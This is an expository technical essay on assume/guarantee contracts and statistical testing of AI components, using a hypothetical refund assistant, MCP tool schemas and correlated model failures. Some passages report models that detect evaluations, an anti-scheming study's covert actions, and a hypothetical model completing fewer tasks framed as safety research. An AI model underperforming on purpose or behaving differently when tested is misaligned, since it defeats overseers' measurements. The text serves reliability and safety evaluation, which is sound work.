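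Stripe rejects a refund larger than the unrefunded part of the original charge. For a $24 order, that limit would have stopped the $2,400 refund but not the 24-cent one. It also wouldn't stop a second refund for the kettle if the same order included a $30 toaster, because $30 would still be refundable after the first. The scaffold therefore needs its own record of which items it has refunded.

Two optional fields are also risky. Leaving out the amount refunds the whole charge, so a scaffold that dropped an amount it could not read would refund the toaster too. Giving "fraudulent" as the reason puts the customer's card and email address on the shop's block lists, and a model might pick that value for a customer who complains of a fraudulent charge. The scaffold can prevent this by always sending "requested_by_customer".

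The payment tool cannot always meet its guarantee to return an error and pay nothing. If the connection breaks after the request, the scaffold cannot determine whether the customer was paid. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes a remedy in which the caller attaches a key to the request. If the caller repeats the request with the same key, Stripe returns the saved result of the first attempt and does not pay again. The scaffold should create one key for each refund and reuse it for every retry, because Stripe would treat a request with a new key as a new refund. Stripe also saves some errors, so if the same error keeps coming back, the scaffold should pass the case to staff.

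### What a tool schema leaves out

Developers often connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic proposed. A server is a program that offers one or more tools. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which is a machine-readable list of the inputs and their types. A tool may also have an output schema, and the server's structured results must then follow it. The server must validate every input. The program that receives the results should check them but is not required to.

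For the payment tool, a schema can require the amount to be a positive whole number and restrict the reason to a fixed list. A change to the Model Context Protocol in July 2026 also allows conditional rules, such as requiring an amount whenever the request names a single item. But a schema describes only one message, so it cannot require that the amount match the price in the order record, or that a repeated request not pay twice.

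Units often appear only in the description. In one of the specification's examples, a weather tool's output schema defines the temperature as a number and adds the description "Temperature in celsius". A different weather tool in another example on the same page reports 72°F. If the first tool returned the Fahrenheit value, 72, the result would pass the schema check, and only a reader of the description could suspect a mistake.

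The standard also has optional annotations, which indicate, for example, whether a tool only reads data, may destroy data or is safe to call twice. A blog post by the Model Context Protocol project (2026) calls these annotations hints, and programs must not trust them unless the server is trusted. The post argues that if an annotation is useful only when it is true, developers need a contract and should enforce it elsewhere, for example through access controls. It adds that a tool's risk depends on the other tools available. A tool that searches a user's e-mail is more dangerous if the agent can also send messages to strangers, and no annotation on the search tool alone can express that.

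This leaves much of the contract to the description, and many descriptions are inaccurate or missing. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools. About 10 percent of the tools did something different from what was described or had effects that the description omitted, and another 11 percent had no description. Overall, 35 percent of the servers had at least one mismatch. According to one tool's description, the user had to approve each order to a currency exchange, but the code submitted orders immediately. Developers who relied on this description would have no reason to add an approval step to their scaffold.

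Descriptions can also be wrong about individual inputs. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, found incorrect meanings for inputs in 3,449 of 10,831 servers, and missing descriptions of results in 3,093. When they had models choose among servers that did the same job, the models picked the one with a well-written description 72 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected by chance. A good description therefore attracts calls regardless of the quality of the code.

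Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, report at least one defect in 97.1 percent of 856 tool descriptions. That figure exaggerates the problem, because a description counted as defective if its average score from three language models was low on any one of six qualities. One of these was the use of examples, which made no significant difference to agents' results in a later experiment. A more worrying finding is that 56 percent of the descriptions did not make the tool's purpose clear.

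When Hasan and colleagues had a model fill in the missing parts of tool descriptions, the longer descriptions raised task completion by a median of 5.85 percentage points, but agents took about two thirds more steps and did worse in one case out of six. Precise details may help more than added length. In one of their examples, the description of a stock-price tool mentions a start and an end without naming these inputs or giving a date format, so the model requests years of prices to answer a question about one month. Specifying the names and the format avoids this.

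### When code cannot check the meaning

A skeptic could object that, even with all these contracts, code can check the form of a reply but not whether it is right. For example, the scaffold can confirm that item 1 is in order 4471, but not that the customer meant item 1.

The objection is correct about the customer's intention, but a program can check much of what people call meaning against data it already has. It can test, for example, whether an item is in the order, whether a tool was available and whether the return period has ended. The programs that Weng and colleagues studied left only 28 percent of their existing constraints on meaning to the prompt and enforced the rest by other means. These may be the easier constraints, because they are the ones developers thought to write.

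Developers can shrink the remainder by giving the model a narrower task. A model that selects from numbered items cannot invent a price, and if the order contains only a kettle, it cannot select the wrong item. But the narrower task excludes unusual requests, so a customer who wants $5 back for a scratched kettle has to wait for staff. If many customers make such requests, the shop has to hire people or widen the task again.

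Reference data, such as the order record, makes more checks possible but can introduce errors. If the lookup tool returned the list price when the customer had used a voucher, the scaffold would pay too much every time, and every check on the item number would still pass. The scaffold's contract therefore assumes that the tool returns the price paid after discounts. No record can show whether the kettle arrived broken, and even a better model could not tell from the customer's message, so the shop has to ask for a photograph or accept some false claims.

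The shop could ask a second model to judge whether the first model's reply matches the customer's intention. Shi and colleagues found that the accuracy of such a judge depends on how the question is worded. They asked a model to compare tool descriptions with code in 400 cases that people had labelled. The model caught only 47 percent of the mismatches when asked whether the description and code were consistent. When asked whether they were inconsistent, it caught every mismatch but also flagged about a quarter of the tools whose descriptions matched their code. Asking both questions and using a third prompt to settle disagreements caught 97 percent of the mismatches with few false alarms.

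Even that 97 percent is too optimistic for everyday use, because half of the 400 cases came from tools that the combined method had flagged. Among the 200 cases it had passed, people found five mismatches. At that rate, it would have missed about 380 mismatches among the roughly 15,100 tools it passed in the full collection, while correctly finding about 1,830. It would then have caught about 83 percent:

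1,830 / (1,830 + 380) ≈ 0.83

Five cases are too few for a precise estimate, but the judge clearly needs its own statistical contract. It is also another call site, and the checks in STORM and Gemini CLI that approved on failure were judges of this kind. If the refund judge returns no answer, the scaffold should pass the case to staff.

A judge may also make the same mistake as the model it checks. Suppose an order contains two kettles, and the customer writes that "the second one" arrived broken. The customer means the second to arrive, but the model and the judge both interpret it as the second on the list. The judge then approves the wrong refund, and would probably do so again if the scaffold called it again.

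## Measuring how often a component keeps its guarantee

The contract for the refund assistant's model guarantees a correct reply at least 99 times out of 100. To check this, the shop has to test a sample. It first has to decide where the sample comes from, what counts as one case and how much risk of a misleading result it will accept.

The sample matters because a program's failure rate depends on how it is used. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the same program can be far more reliable for one user than for another because they give it different inputs. A model that handles staff-written test messages perfectly may do worse with real customers, who make typing errors and complain about two orders at once.

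The unit matters because a small error rate per reply becomes a larger one per conversation. If 0.5 percent of replies are wrong and a conversation has six replies, about 3 percent of conversations contain an error, assuming the errors are independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest a rate per flight for flight control software, since dangerous failures are most likely at take-off and landing. For a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system, they suggest the probability that it fails when needed.

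Testers usually state the risk of a misleading result as a confidence level. A method with 95 percent confidence gives a correct limit on the failure rate in at least 95 percent of repetitions of the whole test. The 95 percent describes the method, and the shop needs it in addition to the 99 percent in the contract.

### Two percentages from the same test

Suppose a component runs 10,000 times. Its assumption A holds in 1,000 runs, and its guarantee G fails in 100 of those. The statement "if A then G" is false only in these 100 runs, so it holds in 99 percent of all runs. But among the 1,000 runs in which A held, the component kept its guarantee in only 900, or 90 percent. The two figures are related by

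P(if A then G) = 1 − P(A) × (1 − P(G given A)).

Here that gives 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. The first figure would still be 99 percent if A had held in only 100 runs and G had failed in every one of them. Similarly, every component satisfies a contract whose assumption can never hold.

Published theories differ on which figure to use. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (Delahaye and Caillaud, 2008) uses the first. So does *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025), which presents a tool for testing physical systems with learned components. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses the second for AI agents, counting only sessions that begin with the preconditions met.

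A buyer who intends to meet the assumption needs to know how often the component keeps its guarantee when the assumption holds. The share of all runs that satisfy the contract is useful for a claim about a whole system, but a supplier can raise it by testing mostly outside the assumption, where a run cannot break the contract. The supplier should therefore also report the share of runs in which the assumption held. If 1 percent of all runs broke the contract and the assumption held in 10 percent, the buyer can calculate that the component failed in 10 percent of the runs where the assumption held.

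### Estimating the refund assistant's error rate

The shop could measure its model in four steps:

1. It draws 3,000 refund conversations at random from the past three months. In 600 of them the prompt does not contain one of the customer's orders, so the contract's assumption fails. The shop sets these aside before anyone looks at the replies, which leaves 2,400 valid cases.
2. Staff write down the correct answer to each case without seeing the model's reply.
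3. They compare the answers and find 12 errors, a rate of 12 / 2,400 = 0.5 percent.
4. The shop calculates a one-sided 95 percent upper limit. This is the error rate at which a test of this size would produce 12 or fewer errors only 5 percent of the time. It is about 0.8 percent.

At an error rate of 0.8 percent, the shop would expect about 19 errors, so getting as few as 12 would take some luck. Since 0.8 percent is below the 1 percent the contract allows, the test supports the contract. It would still have supported the contract with 15 errors, but not with 16, even though 16 errors are only 0.67 percent of the cases.

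The calculation also assumes that staff recognize every error. If the shop instead used a model as a judge, and it caught only 83 percent of errors, as the model that compared tool descriptions with code did, the 12 errors found would suggest a true total of 14 or 15.

### When no test fails

A component that passes every test case can still have a failure rate above zero. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent cases all succeed is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives the 95 percent upper confidence limit, which is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

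| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed, all without failure | Time to label them at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 5.7 years without a break |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 5,700 years without a break |

A test plan that tolerates one failure needs about 4,750 cases for a rate of 1 in 1,000, instead of about 3,000 for a plan that tolerates none. The shop has to choose between the plans before it starts testing.

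### The limits of testing in aviation

The last row of the table is the relevant one for aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be below one in a billion. If the system reads ten inputs a second, it processes 360,000 inputs in that time, so its failure rate per input must be below about 3 in 10^15. At that rate, a single copy would run for an average of 10^10 hours, more than a million years, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

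Fixing each bug they find and projecting the improvement forward may not save engineers enough time to make testing practical. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as its programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and waiting for the last one to cause a failure would take about 340,000 years.

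Slow systems are an exception. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli do not pursue this case because real-time systems are rarely so slow. They note that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it, which is also true of the refund assistant. The shop could run thousands of model calls in parallel, but people would still have to label the cases.

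Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They ask what an observer with no prior opinion about a program should believe after it has run for t₀ hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 10 percent chance of lasting another 9,000. An even chance of lasting a billion hours requires a billion hours of testing without a failure. Prior evidence helps, but usually not enough. If a developer's last ten projects all met their reliability targets, the same kind of reasoning gives the next one an 11/12 probability of meeting its targets.

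The aviation requirement is still reasonable to ask of each critical system, because an aircraft has many of them. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that one failure per billion hours means roughly a 10 percent chance of a single such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but includes a warning that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way. These positions are compatible. The shop can show an error rate below 1 in 1,000 with about a week and a half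 of labelling, but if it needs a rate of one in a billion for some disastrous refund, it has to make that refund impossible in code.

### Putting the inputs into the contract

A component's failure rate depends on its inputs, so Delahaye and Caillaud describe the inputs in the contract. They divide the inputs that the component does not control into two groups. The contract gives a probability distribution for the first group, while inputs in the second group can take any value.

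For the drone in the earlier examples, wind could belong to the first group and the pilot's commands to the second. A wind history then counts as a success only if the drone keeps its guarantee under every possible sequence of commands. A customer can ask a supplier for a drone that succeeds in 90 percent of wind histories under the stated distribution. If the drone later flies somewhere windier and fails more often, the supplier has not broken the contract.

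A contract for a model that handles refunds could require the guarantee to hold for every possible customer message. This would cover people who are trying to trick the model, but nobody can test every message. If the contract instead assumes that messages follow a particular distribution, developers can measure how often the guarantee holds, but the result applies only to customers who write the way the distribution describes.

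*Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (Li, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2017) puts the probability inside the assumption or the guarantee. In its example of an aircraft's electrical system, one requirement is for each battery to have at least 30 percent charge with a probability of at least 95 percent. The contract as a whole is then either true or false, so engineers can use the ordinary rules for refinement. Li and colleagues have equations for the system and a known distribution for the random changes in power demand, so their software can calculate whether the contract holds without sampling. The software uses two approximations, one slightly too strict and one slightly too lenient. If they give different results, it has to make them more precise before it can give an answer.

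The 95 percent battery requirement applies separately at each of 20 time steps, not to the period as a whole. If the steps were independent, the battery would stay above 30 percent through all of them only 36 percent of the time (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). Battery charge changes gradually, so the real figure is probably much higher, but the contract does not guarantee that.

### Testing only what nobody can prove

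Language models and learned camera systems have no equations like those that describe a battery. ScenicProver, the tool by Vin and colleagues, combines proofs about the components that engineers understand with simulated tests of the rest. One case study is a car that brakes automatically when it gets too close to the car in front.

The car estimates the distance with three sensors and uses the median of their readings. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. When both guarantees apply, the median must be accurate, because it is one of the two good readings or lies between them. Vin and colleagues proved this with the proof checker Lean. The proof covered 35 percent of the simulated situations, so the tool could use all its testing time on the other 65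 percent.

After eight hours, the tool had shown with 99.8 percent confidence that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59 percent of cases. Testing the system as a whole for the same time gave a lower bound of 91.55 percent at the same confidence level. The tool's combined method had passed 91.55 percent within 15 minutes.

The second case study is a drone that flies along a wall in wind. Proofs and sensor guarantees covered 53 percent of the situations. The lower limit on success rose from 99.61 to 99.81 percent, both with 99.9 percent confidence, so the upper limit on failure fell by about half, from 0.39 to 0.19 percent. The rule of three predicts roughly this drop, because about half the situations no longer needed a simulation and the same eight hours could cover twice as many.

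The results depend on the sensor makers' guarantees, which Vin and colleagues assumed rather than tested. The results also apply only to the simulation, and the paper leaves the difference between simulation and reality to future work. In the car study, the simulated camera reported the true distance plus a small random error, so the tests involved no learned vision system. A real one may fail repeatedly under certain conditions, such as when the sun is low, and random errors would not reproduce that pattern.

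### Counting whole sessions

AI agents often work through many steps, so Bhardwaj's contracts cover whole sessions. Each contract has hard rules, which the agent must never break, and soft rules, which it may break briefly. If a contract sets p = 0.99, δ = 0.1 and k = 3, the agent must obey every hard rule at every step in at least 99 percent of sessions. In at least 99 percent of sessions, it must also recover within three steps whenever its compliance with the soft rules falls below 90 percent. Both 99 percent figures cover only sessions that start with the preconditions met.

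Recovery makes a large difference on paper. In Bhardwaj's example, an agent complies at each step with a probability of 99 percent, so it gets through 100 steps without a violation only 37 percent of the time. If a recovery procedure repairs 95 percent of violations, at least 95 percent of sessions have no unrepaired violation:

1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.95

This suits a rule about polite language, since the agent can apologize in the next message. Payments need a hard rule because the agent cannot take back a refund with another message.

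Bhardwaj evaluated the idea in 1,980 sessions, all based on the same ten financial advice tasks. The main experiment tested seven models, each in 30 sessions under a contract and 30 without one. GPT-4o-mini, which was also one of the seven models, judged whether the agents had followed the rules.

Agents under a contract followed 82.9 percent of the soft rules on average, compared with 98.2 percent for agents without one. Bhardwaj argues that the contract only revealed violations that would otherwise have stayed invisible. But according to the paper, the same evaluator applied the same rules to both groups, so violations should have been equally visible in both. Either the agents followed the soft rules less well when they had a contract, or the scoring treated the groups differently. Agents with a contract followed slightly more of the hard rules, 97.3 percent compared with 96.1, but the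 difference was statistically significant for only two of the seven models.

These percentages also differ from p: they are the average share of rules that an agent followed, while p is the share of sessions without a single hard violation. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.6 percent for hard rules under a contract, yet it broke them 1.93 times per session on average. Even if a model had no hard violations in 30 sessions, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate would be almost 10 percent. Demonstrating p = 0.99 would take about 300 sessions without a hard violation.

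A later experiment removed parts of the contract to see which ones mattered. Each model's average drift score, which measures how far an agent departs from its expected behavior, is identical to three decimal places in all five versions of the contract (0.084 for GPT-5.2). Independent sessions would almost never agree so exactly, so the five versions probably share the same sessions, although Bhardwaj describes all 600 as independent. The definition of p, δ and k is still useful to developers, but they will have to gather their own evidence that an agent meets it.

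### Repeated cases, new customers and attackers

The arithmetic for the refund assistant assumes that the 2,400 cases are independent. Suppose the shop had taken 240 customer messages and had a model reword each one ten times. If all ten versions of a message tended to succeed or fail together, the shop would have only about 240 independent results. With no errors, the upper limit would be 3/240, or 1.25 percent, instead of 0.125 percent. Bhardwaj's 30 sessions have the same weakness, because they are ten tasks repeated three times.

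An estimate can also go out of date without any change to the model. The shop's 12 errors might break down like this:

| Type of order | Cases | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item | 2,000 | 4 | 0.2% |
| Several items | 400 | 8 | 2% |

If half of December's refund requests concern orders with several items, the expected error rate rises to 1.1 percent and the model breaks its contract. A separate guarantee for each type of order would help the shop anticipate this, but each would be estimated from fewer cases. For orders with several items, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3.6 percent.

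New uses can change a component's inputs much more than a busy season does. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on difficult problems for long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw kinds of failure that existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures and later restored limited access. The earlier evaluations may have been accurate for the tasks they contained, but a longer task gives a model more opportunities to do something unwanted.

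Attackers are harder to deal with because they choose the input. If one message in a million makes the refund model select every item in an order, ordinary customers may never send it, but an attacker who discovers it can send it every time and get a failure rate of 100 percent. Even an attack that works on 1 percent of attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

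Bhardwaj tested agents with hostile messages in 720 of the sessions. GPT-5.2 kept every hard rule, while Llama 3.3 70B's compliance fell from 100 to 93.3 percent when it received contradictory instructions. These results cover only the attacks in the experiment. A real attacker can see which attacks fail and try others, so the shop should rely on the scaffold's own checks to limit how much a fooled model can pay out.

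### A condition that nobody thought to list

A contract can also omit a condition that affects the result. For example, a coding model might complete 80 percent of its tasks when the prompt presents them as research on AI capabilities, but only 60 percent when it presents the same tasks as safety research.

If the model's contract assumes only a clear coding task with suitable tools, and its developers test equal numbers of both kinds of task, they will report a completion rate of about 70 percent. That figure is too high for safety teams and too low for other teams. More tests would make it more precise but would not reveal the gap between the two groups. Developers who had checked whether a task's stated purpose affects completion could still miss the gap if they had run that check on an earlier model that showed none.

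Developers can look for such conditions by recording many properties of each test case and comparing failure rates. If they compare 20 properties that make no difference, each at the 5 percent level, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will appear to matter, assuming the comparisons are independent. They can use a second sample to check whether an effect is real. Deciding what to record is harder, because a request's stated purpose does not look like a technical condition the way temperature or message length does.

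### Models that suspect a test

Being tested can itself be such a condition. Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment* describes work in which OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research trained two models to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. Covert actions fell about 30-fold, but the models often detected that they were being tested, which made it harder to assess how much the training had achieved.

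A model may behave differently when it suspects a test. If it does, the test does not measure its behavior in ordinary use, which is what the contract covers. Suppose a developer runs 2,400 test cases without a failure, but the model expresses suspicion in 95 percent of them. For the other 120 cases, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 2.5 percent on the failure rate, compared with 0.125 percent for the full set. Even the 2.5 percent limit is uncertain, because the model may not express its suspicion and the 120 cases may be unusual in other ways.

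The refund shop has a fairly good remedy: it can replay real conversations exactly as the model would receive them, so little distinguishes a test from a real customer's conversation. Realistic tests are harder to build for rare and dangerous situations, such as an opportunity to disable a safety control, because developers have few real examples and must not create the danger just to observe the model's response.

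### What newer statistical methods can repair

Another common mistake is to keep testing until the result looks good. Suppose the shop wants to rule out an error rate of 1 in 1,000. It plans to test 3,000 cases and allow no errors, but it finds one and decides to continue to 4,750 cases, where one error would be acceptable. Either plan alone has about a 5 percent chance of approving a model whose true error rate is 1 in 1,000. Switching from the first to the second raises that chance to about 7.6 percent, and further extensions would raise it again. ScenicProver avoids this by fixing the number of tests in advance.

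Anytime-valid tests let developers check the results as often as they like and stop when they choose. For the 1 percent limit in the refund contract, the shop could start with a score of 1, multiply it by 0.995/0.99, or about 1.005, after each correct reply, and halve it after each error. If the true error rate is 1 percent or more, the score does not rise on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The shop can therefore accept the model as soon as the score reaches 20. With 12 errors in 2,400 cases, the score would be about 41, so the model would pass. However, a model that makes no errors needs about 595 cases to pass, compared with about 300 under a fixed plan. Bhardwaj proposes a closely related method, the sequential probability ratio test, for certifying agents.

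Conformal prediction addresses a different problem, that a model's own confidence may be unreliable. Suppose the model scores every possible answer to a refund request, and the shop has 999 past cases with known correct answers. The shop sets the cutoff at the 990th-highest score among those correct answers. For a new message, the scaffold keeps every answer that scores at least that high. If the new message comes from the same population as the old ones, the kept answers have at least a 99 percent chance of including the correct one, even if the model's scores are poorly calibrated. The scaffold can act when only one answer remains and pass the case to staff otherwise.

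The 99 percent is an average over all messages, including those that go to staff. If half of the messages are left with a single answer, all the errors could fall in that half, and 2 percent of the automatic refunds would be wrong. The shop would have to measure the error rate for that group separately to find out.

Neither method helps when the sampled cases differ from those in use. An anytime-valid test lets the shop keep sampling through December, but the score it built up by November is evidence only about November's orders. A conformal cutoff has the same weakness. If the model detected that the 999 past cases were a test, the cutoff reflects how it scores answers when it detects a test.

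## Combining statistical guarantees into a claim about the whole system

The refund shop can test its model to learn how often that one component keeps its guarantee. But a customer gets the right refund only if the lookup tool returns the right record, the model picks the right item and the payment tool pays once. Even if the shop knows each part's success rate, what it can conclude about the whole system depends on how the parts' failures overlap and whether each part receives the same kinds of input in the system as in its tests.

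### When every part has to work

Suppose three parts succeed in 99, 98 and 97 percent of runs, so they fail in 1, 2 and 3 percent. In the worst case, no two parts fail in the same run, so the system fails in 6 percent of runs and succeeds in 94 percent. In the best case, the two better parts fail only in runs where the worst part also fails, and the system succeeds in 97 percent. If the parts fail independently, the system succeeds in 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 94.1 percent of runs.

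For m parts with success rates p1 to pm, the general rule is

max(0, p1 + … + pm − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ the smallest p.

These are the Fréchet bounds. Nobody can narrow them using the separate rates alone, because both extremes are possible.

| Parts | Floor | If independent | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, at 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.941 | 0.97 |
| Twenty at 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.818 | 0.99 |
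| Four at 0.75 | 0 | 0.316 | 0.75 |

In the last row, each of the four parts fails in a quarter of runs, so if no two fail in the same run, every run has a failure. The floor is much more useful when the parts are reliable. For the three parts above, assuming independence raises the figure by only a tenth of a percentage point, so developers may as well add up the failure rates and avoid the assumption.

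Confidence levels combine in the same way. If three success rates are each 95 percent lower confidence limits, all three limits are correct with at least 85 percent confidence. To keep 95 percent confidence for the system, the developers need about 98.3 percent for each part.

As a result, testing parts separately can take many more cases than testing the assembled system. To show that 20 parts together succeed 99 percent of the time, developers would have to show that each part fails in at most 0.05 percent of runs. By the rule of three, that takes about 6,000 cases per part without a failure, or 120,000 in all, before any allowance for combining confidence levels. Testing the assembled system would take about 300. Separate tests are mainly useful when developers reuse parts, because ten models, ten tools and ten scaffolds can form 1,000 systems but include only 30 components to test.

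### The exact figure

The chain rule of probability gives the success rate exactly, with no assumption about independence:

P(all succeed) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2).

Suppose the first part succeeds in 99 percent of runs, the second in 98.5 percent of the runs in which the first succeeded, and the third in 98 percent of the runs in which both others did. The system then succeeds in 0.99 × 0.985 × 0.98 ≈ 95.6 percent of runs.

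The conditional rates are hard to get because someone has to run the parts together. Anyone who has run all three together often enough to estimate the last factor can instead count how often the whole system succeeded. The factors are still useful for finding which part to improve.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, apply the chain rule to AI agents and describe further difficulties. Each step of an agent's run depends on earlier steps, but standard formulas require independent cases. The uncertainty in each factor adds to the uncertainty in the product. If developers replace the model, they have to estimate every factor again from new runs.

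### Chains and backups

The three parts form a chain, which fails if any part fails. A backup pair fails only if both parts fail. Correlation between failures helps a chain and harms a backup pair, as two parts that each fail 10 percent of the time show:

| How the failures fall | Chain fails | Backup pair fails |
|---|---|---|
| Never in the same run | 20% | 0% |
| Independently | 19% | 1% |
| Always in the same run | 10% | 10% |

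If two parts each succeed 90 percent of the time, a chain that needs both succeeds 81 percent of the time when their failures are independent and 90 percent of the time when they always fail together. If the second part is instead a backup for the first, always failing together raises the pair's chance of failure from 1 percent to 10 percent, because the backup never works when the first part has failed.

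The algebra is short. Let c be the covariance of the two failures, which measures how far they depart from independence. Then

P(both succeed) = p1 × p2 + c

P(both fail) = (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) + c.

The same c appears in both lines, and it is positive when the parts tend to fail together. In this example, c is 0.09 when the failures overlap completely.

When two parts' failures are positively correlated, assuming independence overestimates the chance that at least one fails and underestimates the chance that both fail at once. Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about the direction of the error because they use "joint failure" for different events. In May, Bensalem and colleagues wrote that the assumption overestimates joint failure, which makes the resulting figures "valid but potentially too conservative". Their system is safe only if every layer works, so they must mean that at least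 one layer fails. In August, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj warned in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* that the assumption underestimates joint failure, by which they mean both parts failing at once, and so gives redundant parts too much credit.

Multiplying success rates is therefore safe for a two-part chain only if the failures are positively correlated. If one model fails mostly on short messages and the other mostly on long ones, the chain's success rate is slightly below the product, but still no lower than the floor.

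A series of safety checks acts as a chain when the claim is that every check does its own job, because a single failure makes that claim false. The checks act as backups for the claim that no dangerous plan gets past all of them, since a plan would have to get past every check. A developer who multiplies the checks' miss rates to estimate how often this happens may be far too optimistic, because the checks may tend to miss the same plans.

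The refund model and a judge that reviews its replies are also a backup pair, since a wrong refund goes out only if the model errs and the judge misses the error. The shop can avoid assuming independence by testing the judge on the model's own errors, which measures the judge's miss rate when the model is wrong. However, the shop's test produced only 12 errors. If the judge misses two of them, its estimated miss rate is 17 percent, but the 95 percent upper limit is about 44 percent. Staff could get a more precise figure by inventing a thousand wrong replies, but it would not show whether the judge tends to miss the kinds of errors the model makes.

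### Whether copies of a model fail together

Bhardwaj's first paper on agent contracts multiplied success rates under a stated assumption of independence. The second paper tests that assumption. In the main experiment, two agents worked one after the other on 18,000 retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or screening a transaction against a watchlist. Ordinary code scored every answer, so no judge model could introduce correlations. The first agent always ran Mistral Small 24B. The second ran the same model, a smaller one from the same company (Ministral 8B) or Google's Gemma 3 12B, with 6,000 tasks for each.

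| Second agent | Its failure rate | Tasks that at least one agent failed | Tasks that both failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 37.2% | 2,418 | 2,177 (90.0%) |
| Different model, same company | 50.8% | 3,112 | 2,289 (73.6%) |
| Different model, different company | 36.9% | 2,501 | 1,987 (79.4%) |

If two copies of one model failed independently, both would fail on 14.6 percent of all tasks. In the experiment, both failed on 36.3 percent. This correlation helped because the agents formed a chain, which needs both to succeed. Multiplying their success rates gives 38 percent of tasks, but both succeeded on 59.7 percent. If a designer had used the second copy as a backup, it would have failed on nine out of ten tasks where it was needed.

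The smaller Mistral model often failed alone, which lowered the overlap and makes the last column seem to show that changing companies makes matters worse. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore also compared odds ratios, which are much less sensitive to differences in how often models fail. The odds ratio is the second agent's odds of failing when the first has failed, divided by its odds when the first has succeeded. It equals 1 if the failures are independent. It was about 780 for two copies of one model, 130 for two models from one company and 107 for models from different companies. The drop from 780 is statistically clear, but the difference between 130 and 107 is within sampling error. Before the experiment, the team had predicted that correlation would fall at both steps, and it reported the second as a null result.

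In a chain, the second agent may fail only because the first passed it a bad result. To separate this effect from shared weaknesses, the team ran smaller experiments in which agents never saw each other's output. Two copies of the same model still failed together on 83 to 85 percent of the tasks that at least one of them failed.

Part of the overlap probably comes from the tasks themselves. Models from different companies also failed together on most of the tasks that at least one of them failed, and a task that is too hard for one mid-sized model is often too hard for another. All agents also had the same short limit on answer length. The experiment cannot fully separate a model's identity from its ability, and it does not show how large the effect would be for frontier models. In a smaller test with the much stronger Grok 4.5 as the first agent, both agents failed 33 of the 113 tasks that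 at least one of them failed (29 percent).

The null result about companies also rests on one substitute model of each kind. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers far more models, including 349 from one public leaderboard. In two of its three datasets, models from the same company were somewhat more likely to agree when both were wrong. More accurate models also agreed more often on their errors, so the problem is unlikely to disappear as models improve. Choosing a different company may help a little, but the August experiment supports choosing a different model much more strongly.

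It is less clear how often this causes trouble in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists correlated failures as a risk when agents share a base model or tools, but describes the evidence from deployed systems as limited.

### What a vote adds

Developers often ask several models the same question and take the majority answer. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) calculate that five agents, each with a 5 percent error rate, produce a wrong majority in about 0.11 percent of cases. They report 3.4 errors per million with up to 13 agents.

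The five-agent calculation assumes independence. The paper from Patel and colleagues, who work at the company Lyzr, also has a formula for correlated errors. In a fraction ρ of cases all agents are right or wrong together, and otherwise they err independently, so

error rate = (1 − ρ) × (independent error rate) + ρ × p.

The paper estimates the correlation between models from different families at about 0.08. With p = 0.05, the formula's second term alone is 0.4 percent, or 4,000 errors per million, and adding agents does not reduce it. The paper gives the highest tolerable correlation as about 0.99 because of an algebra mistake. For 13 agents, the formula allows only about 0.00005 if the error rate is to stay below 3.4 per million.

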